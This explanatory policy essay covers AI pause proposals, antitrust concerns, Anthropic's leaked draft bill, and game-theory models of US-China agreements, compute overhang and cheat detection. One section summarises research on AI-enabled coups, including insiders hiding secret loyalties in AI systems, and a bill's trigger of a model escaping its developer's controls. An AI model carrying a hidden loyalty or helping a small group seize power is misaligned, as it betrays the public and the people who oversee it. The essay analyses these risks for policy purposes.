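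In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for advice on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old guidelines would have given little protection to an industry-wide pause. Their safe zone for joint research required at least three comparable independent efforts outside the collaboration, and an effective pause would leave hardly any.

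The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies across the AI industry, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't have started in response to the calls for a slowdown.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so this was not a scientific poll, but it suggests that doubts about an exemption extend well beyond the current administration.

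### The case that the leaders are protecting themselves

The charge of regulatory capture is strongest if it assumes that Amodei is sincere. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that established companies often want rules that suit them. A burden that handicaps a company acting alone can become an advantage once the government imposes it on weaker rivals. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for business reasons, so the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Il Foglio thinks Amodei has both kinds of reasons for wanting regulation.

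Smaller developers fear that a freeze would preserve today's ranking. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is supported by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best. He told NPR that in a freeze, whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that locked-out companies must either sell to a leader or close, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

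Whether they are right depends on the type of limit. Suppose a follower is six months of full-speed work behind the leader, and a limit lasts a year.

| Limit | Months until the follower reaches the leader's starting level | Leader's advantage after a year, in months of full-speed work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Everyone stops | 18 | 6 |
| Everyone works at half speed | 12 | 6 |
| Only the leader works at half speed | 6 | None |
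| Nobody may pass the leader's starting level | 6 | None |

The second and third rows support Bellamy because the leader keeps its whole advantage and the follower spends longer selling an inferior product, perhaps until its money runs out. In the last two rows, the follower catches up.

Critics seem to have combined two different complaints. When a few leaders agree to slow down, their customers lose, but companies outside the agreement gain. Ferguson's moat comes from rules that also bind outsiders, or that cost a small company as much as a large one. David Sacks made both complaints when he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said the exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. The two companies are not yet a duopoly, since Google also has leading models, but an industry-wide agreement could become a cartel if its members used it to discuss prices or customers.

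Lawmakers can also write limits that bind only the leading developers. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan placed its main safety duties, which were safety plans and audits, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A speed limit could have a similar threshold, preferably based on a model's ability because revenue tests have gaps. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies can bear heavy regulation. That is a good objection to requiring the same paperwork from everyone, but it is much weaker against a limit that a small developer wouldn't reach for years.

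### Anthropic's leaked bill

The best evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress is a draft bill that its lobbyists were showing to lawmakers in October. The bill would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators and would override some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

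The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so a regulator would have struggled to use it as proof that something far worse, enough to meet the $1 billion threshold, was imminent.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to make new rules. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

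Bullock also raised a more sympathetic reading. A president who disliked one AI company could abuse a shutdown power, and Anthropic has reason to worry about that because the Pentagon banned it in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval is a normal protection against such abuse. The high threshold and the limits on state laws are harder to explain this way, since a court could prevent abuse under a lower threshold too.

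Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the threshold came from California law. But California uses it to define which risks a company must plan for and report, while the draft used it to decide when officials could stop a model. Cimino also pointed out that the bill would let a court halt a model's internal use, which Mowshowitz accepted as a big improvement. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said the company was open to discussing the rest. Whether or not Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, safety advocates, its natural allies, were among the first to object, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of them as "viscerally angry".

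The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he says that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules in the open and distrust the industry. That is a fair reason not to treat every Anthropic proposal as a plot, but it applies less well to the bill, which Anthropic had shown only to a few congressional offices before someone leaked it. The company also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Public attention also tends to fade after a law passes, when officials write the details and companies send their experts to help.

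Amodei himself replied by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that these included supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions make it hard to believe that the company cares only about profit, but they don't show that a particular clause is in the public interest. The revisions after the leak suggest that outside criticism is a better check than Anthropic's record.

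### Fewer developers and the danger of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most direct argument against a small club of developers. Amodei worries about drones that never refuse an order. The paper extends this worry to AI that could replace officials and technicians, whose cooperation plotters have also always needed.

They describe three ways a coup could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army later buys. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy. If there are few developers, a plotter has fewer people to win over, and others may lack AI strong enough to detect or resist the attempt.

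Competition between AI suppliers might make a coup less likely. In an invented example, an army runs entirely on one company's AI, and there is a 2% chance that somebody has secretly made it loyal to them. If the army uses three independent suppliers, each with the same risk, and a coup needs the systems of at least two, the chance that enough systems are compromised falls to about 0.12%. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 6%. More suppliers make the country safer only if the uncompromised systems can stop a compromised one. The suppliers also have to be truly independent, which is doubtful for companies that share investors, cloud providers and former employees.

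This argument may count most against a pause that covers only public release. The leaders would go on improving their models and using them internally while everyone else used older ones, which would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A pause in training wouldn't widen that gap in access, but the leaders would still have the models they had already built.

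### Slowing the race without protecting the leaders

A law could let anyone develop AI up to a set level of capability and require adequate safeguards beyond it. This option does best at both removing the reward for rushing ahead and letting followers catch up. The limit should cover internal use as well as sales, so that the leaders can't keep the strongest models for themselves. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a law instead of an agreement with each other.

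In the race models, a leader can take time over safety only while it is comfortably ahead. The ceiling lets followers catch up, so lifting it on a set date could start a closer and more dangerous race. To avoid this, officials would have to wait until developers met a safety standard before raising it. Safeguards also cost money, and a small company that can't afford them would stay below the ceiling. Publishing safety methods, or letting small developers use a publicly funded testing centre, would reduce the advantage this gives large companies.

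Inspection can help even without a new law. If embedded evaluators report that a company has kept its own public promise, rivals can decide separately whether to do the same. The reports should leave out research plans and planned release dates. Omitting these protects competition and, if the race models are right, safety.

If Congress grants an exemption, it can limit the exemption to sharing test results, warnings and safety methods, with a government lawyer present and a published record. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. If the exemption also let companies set the pace of AI development, the leading companies would have a say in when their rivals could catch up. Congress would do better to limit the pace itself, even though passing a law would take longer than an agreement between five chief executives.

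## An international pause and what happens when it ends

Congress can slow down only the developers that American law reaches. If China kept going and overtook the United States, a catastrophe could begin in a Chinese laboratory instead, and American restraint might have delayed it only by the time China took to catch up. This argument is as strong as any for the view that regulation can only delay a catastrophe. How strong it is depends on how long the American lead would last and whether the two governments could jointly pause development for longer than that.

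### How long the American lead would last

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, independently estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch compares released models, so it can't detect a lead in models that either side keeps for internal use.

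AI Futures thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is longer than the American lead. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. During a halt, they would have less to copy as they caught up, and would have to do the last part of the work themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula for a leader and a follower. In a simple version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader stops,

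catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. For a six-month lead to last twelve months, u must be about 3.9, which means copying would have to supply about 80% of the follower's progress. The share would have to be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share for China. If Chinese companies copied nothing, a six-month lead would last only six months, so the estimate of a year depends on how much China relies on American work.

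In the model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security at American companies would slow copying, and limits on chip exports might slow the follower's research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of protection against theft, and that a few months of quick fixes won't get them to the top level. AI Futures concludes that slowing down while improving security could increase the American lead, because a company that races ahead with poor security may lose its best model to China soon after building it.

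A badly designed national rule can make things worse, though. In Gan's scenario, which uses the same 18-month takeoff period and 75% risk as the earlier papers, requiring AI research to use older models lowers the leader's own risk to 68%. But with a follower racing, the same rule raises the risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff and the follower draws close while both have very dangerous systems. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power and giving safety 25% spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the world's risk to 41%. Slowing down late may therefore be the wrong plan for a country with a rival close behind, even though it has advantages when there are no rivals.

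### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause stops companies from improving their models, but chip factories may keep running. Idle chips, which AI Futures calls "dry tinder", would then pile up and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. This stockpile of computing power is called a compute overhang.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The table applies those assumptions to a leader that pauses at the start of an 18-month takeoff period and then returns to full speed.

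| Length of pause | Computing power at restart | Length of takeoff after restart | Total delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A three-year pause therefore delays the final stage by less than two years and shortens the most dangerous period to less than four months. Regulators who needed six months to write a rule would be too late. The overhang would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during a pause, which seems likely if they couldn't use them to build better models. It would also be smaller if research were limited by something other than computing power, such as a shortage of good ideas.

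One remedy is to limit how many chips each country may install, so that they don't pile up. Another is to end the pause gradually, so that companies can at first move only a small part of the extra computing power into capability research. AI Futures proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which borrows from nuclear deterrence and would put both countries' chips at risk if the pact collapsed. Carrying out the threat would remove the overhang, but it would also destroy a great deal of useful computing power and might start a war.

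AI Futures also wants to prepare data centres so that their chips can only run existing models. Without this preparation, it thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped.

### What a joint pause could achieve

Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe give the most detailed comparison between stopping alone and stopping together. In every pause Gan considers, developers move computing power from capability research to safety.

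| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff, if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% | 79% |

An international agreement is valuable because it allows a longer pause, whereas a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. For pauses of equal length, stopping together is only slightly safer than stopping alone. A joint pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 29% if the leader pauses alone.

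The low figures depend on safety research being very productive. With the extra computing power, each month of the pause removes about 17% of the danger at every later stage, twice the model's usual rate. Over two years, this compounds to a reduction of almost 99%. The rate is based on the same AI Futures guess as Gan's earlier results.

The model also assumes that hurrying a step to a stronger system doesn't make that step more dangerous, which makes a sudden restart look safer. People who worry about an overhang think haste does make each step more dangerous, because nobody has time to notice a warning. If they are right, 6.7% is too low.

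A longer takeoff makes pauses less effective because the dangerous work continues for longer after the restart. After a two-year pause, the leader needs about 17.5 more months to finish a takeoff that would originally have taken 36, compared with 6.5 months for the shorter takeoff. Meanwhile, the follower continues with its own systems, and Gan assumes it learns about safety only half as fast. The best time for a lone leader to pause also moves from the start of takeoff to almost 15 months into it.

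The last column shows the most important assumption behind Gan's main figures, which is that all danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, perhaps because it uses its new AI to stop dangerous work elsewhere. But a country able to do that to a rival nuclear power might also be able to do whatever else it liked. The 6.7% is therefore the risk from unsafe AI in a world where somebody has already gained enormous power. Without that assumption, the same two-year pause leaves a risk of 79%. The pause would only have delayed most of the risk, because the less careful country would still go through its own dangerous period.

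### Time to catch a cheat

A joint pause also gives each country a reason to cheat. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, so the leader has a year to find out and restart. If the follower waits until two years into the pause, it has 16 times as many chips and needs only 5.74 months. The visible gap between the two countries is the same in both cases, but the leader's time to respond, which is the clock in Gan's title, is less than half as long in the second.

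Gan uses a game to work out when the shrinking time would end the agreement. At each review, both countries decide whether to go on. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the pact and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being answered in time gets 3.2, while one that is caught ends up in the race and gets 1.0. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q.

This falls to 2.5 when q is about 32%, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat to make cheating unattractive. But a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that expects its rival to make mistakes or take foolish risks would want a higher chance of detection.

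If the follower needs w months to catch up, enough inspection to reach 32% lowers each country's payoff by 10.3/w in the model's units. Each gains 1.5 from keeping the pact, so neither will accept a reduction larger than that.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough inspection | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
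| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. That is the last review at which both countries would still agree to continue the pause. After that, they would probably race, with far more computing power than they had at the start.

The date of the last review depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can last through month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. The last review moves forward to month 10.9 if a government takes two months to restart its own programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The effect of faster doubling suggests that a limit on new chips would delay the last review as well as reduce the overhang.

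Gan also considers a pact that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research and has inspectors check it. This makes keeping the pact less dangerous, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. In the example, the risk under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%, and the last review moves from month 18.9 to 25.5. The benefit is larger with a 36-month takeoff, where matched research cuts the risk after a three-year joint pause from 10.3% to 1.5%, mainly because the follower's systems become safer.

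A pact is easier to keep when the countries are unequal. If the follower is still six months behind but has as many chips as the leader and doesn't need to copy, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the standard cost of inspection. The United States might therefore get a more stable agreement now than after China has built up its chip industry, though China has less reason to accept a pause that keeps it behind.

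The dates are much less certain than the general idea. Gan chose the values in the game and set its risks lower than the catastrophe estimates. With the scenario's own risks, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement then works only between about months 6 and 10, after some safety research has made a race less deadly. The game also assumes that being overtaken even temporarily is a disaster. If only finishing first matters, the leader could wait out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated throughout, and still finish first.

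AI Futures describes an agreement in which the United States and China would pause AI development at roughly the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, companies would train models only in audited data centres, and research would be open. This five-year pause is more than twice as long as Gan's main example allows, even with matched safety research. Such a pact would need much cheaper inspection, a limit on chips, or both.

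### When a country would want to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a ban on developing superintelligence could serve a country's own interests. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

In their model, two countries either race, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, or pause and avoid that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control costs both countries C. If s is the safety level of a country that races (0.85 here), q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and W is the winner's advantage, a country prefers to pause

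- if its rival pauses, once C is at least W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1
- even if its rival races, once C is at least sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

B measures how much racing improves a country's chances. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table uses σ = 0.2 and W = 1, which means the loser gets nothing. In the last column, one country has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice.

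| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Two equal countries | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

A moratorium seems easy in the model because human extinction would surely be more than three times as bad as winning is good, but the model assumes only a mild "pause". A country that pauses while an equal rival races still has a 32% chance of building superintelligence first, which makes little sense if it has really stopped.

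Suppose instead that a country can't win if it stops while its rival races. It then faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe whether it stops or races, so the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model, and it never gains by stopping alone. Two equal countries could still pause together once C passed about 2.3, but only if each trusted the other to pause. The paper therefore supports a verified agreement more than it supports stopping first and hoping the rival follows.

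Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but most of it is two or three years old, and founding an institute doesn't require a country to give up any lead. They also quote an argument against a moratorium from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

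The usual argument for racing gives each country a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste raises several risks, including a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead might not be enough, and a losing rival could steal the winning model or attack the data centre that runs it.

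With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so their case depends on changing what the rival does. They argue that racing convinces a rival to race too, while cooperation brings extra benefits and makes restraint more likely. They also wrote that no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, but this was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now.

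They say an agreement would need inspections, so that no one has to trust a rival's promises, and penalties severe enough to deter cheating. They admit that few people have worked out what those penalties should be. Economic sanctions are the obvious starting point, but a country that expected to win control of the world might not fear them.

Another option is deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors propose starting with covert means or cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence but would not work forever, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If a threatened country defended itself well against hackers, only missiles would be left. Deterrence might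 therefore delay an AI catastrophe while making nuclear war more likely.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, and their governments now talk about AI risk. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

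The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide.

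Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, though companies with American headquarters are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. In Gan's model, such a limit lengthens the time China needs to catch up, which would make an American pause safer. But China would have to agree to any joint pause, and it may see the limit as proof that the United States wants to win.

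Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it. Keeping people in charge of weapons would make one kind of disaster less likely, but it wouldn't slow AI research.

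Neither Trump nor Xi has asked for a slowdown. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, and said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". But he mainly wants other countries to have access to AI, including through open-source models that anyone can copy. Wider copying would help poorer countries, but it would also shrink the lead of whoever is ahead and make it harder to check compliance with a pause.

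The next meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The reported agreements don't limit the training of models or provide for counting chips or inspecting data centres, so the two countries are still far from a pause that either could verify.

Exchanging testing methods could matter sooner. If a leader pauses alone for a year and the follower then completes its own takeoff, Gan puts the total risk at 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if it adopts half of what the leader learns. Neither improvement requires the two countries to stop together, but American developers would have to share safety methods with Chinese competitors, who would have to use them.
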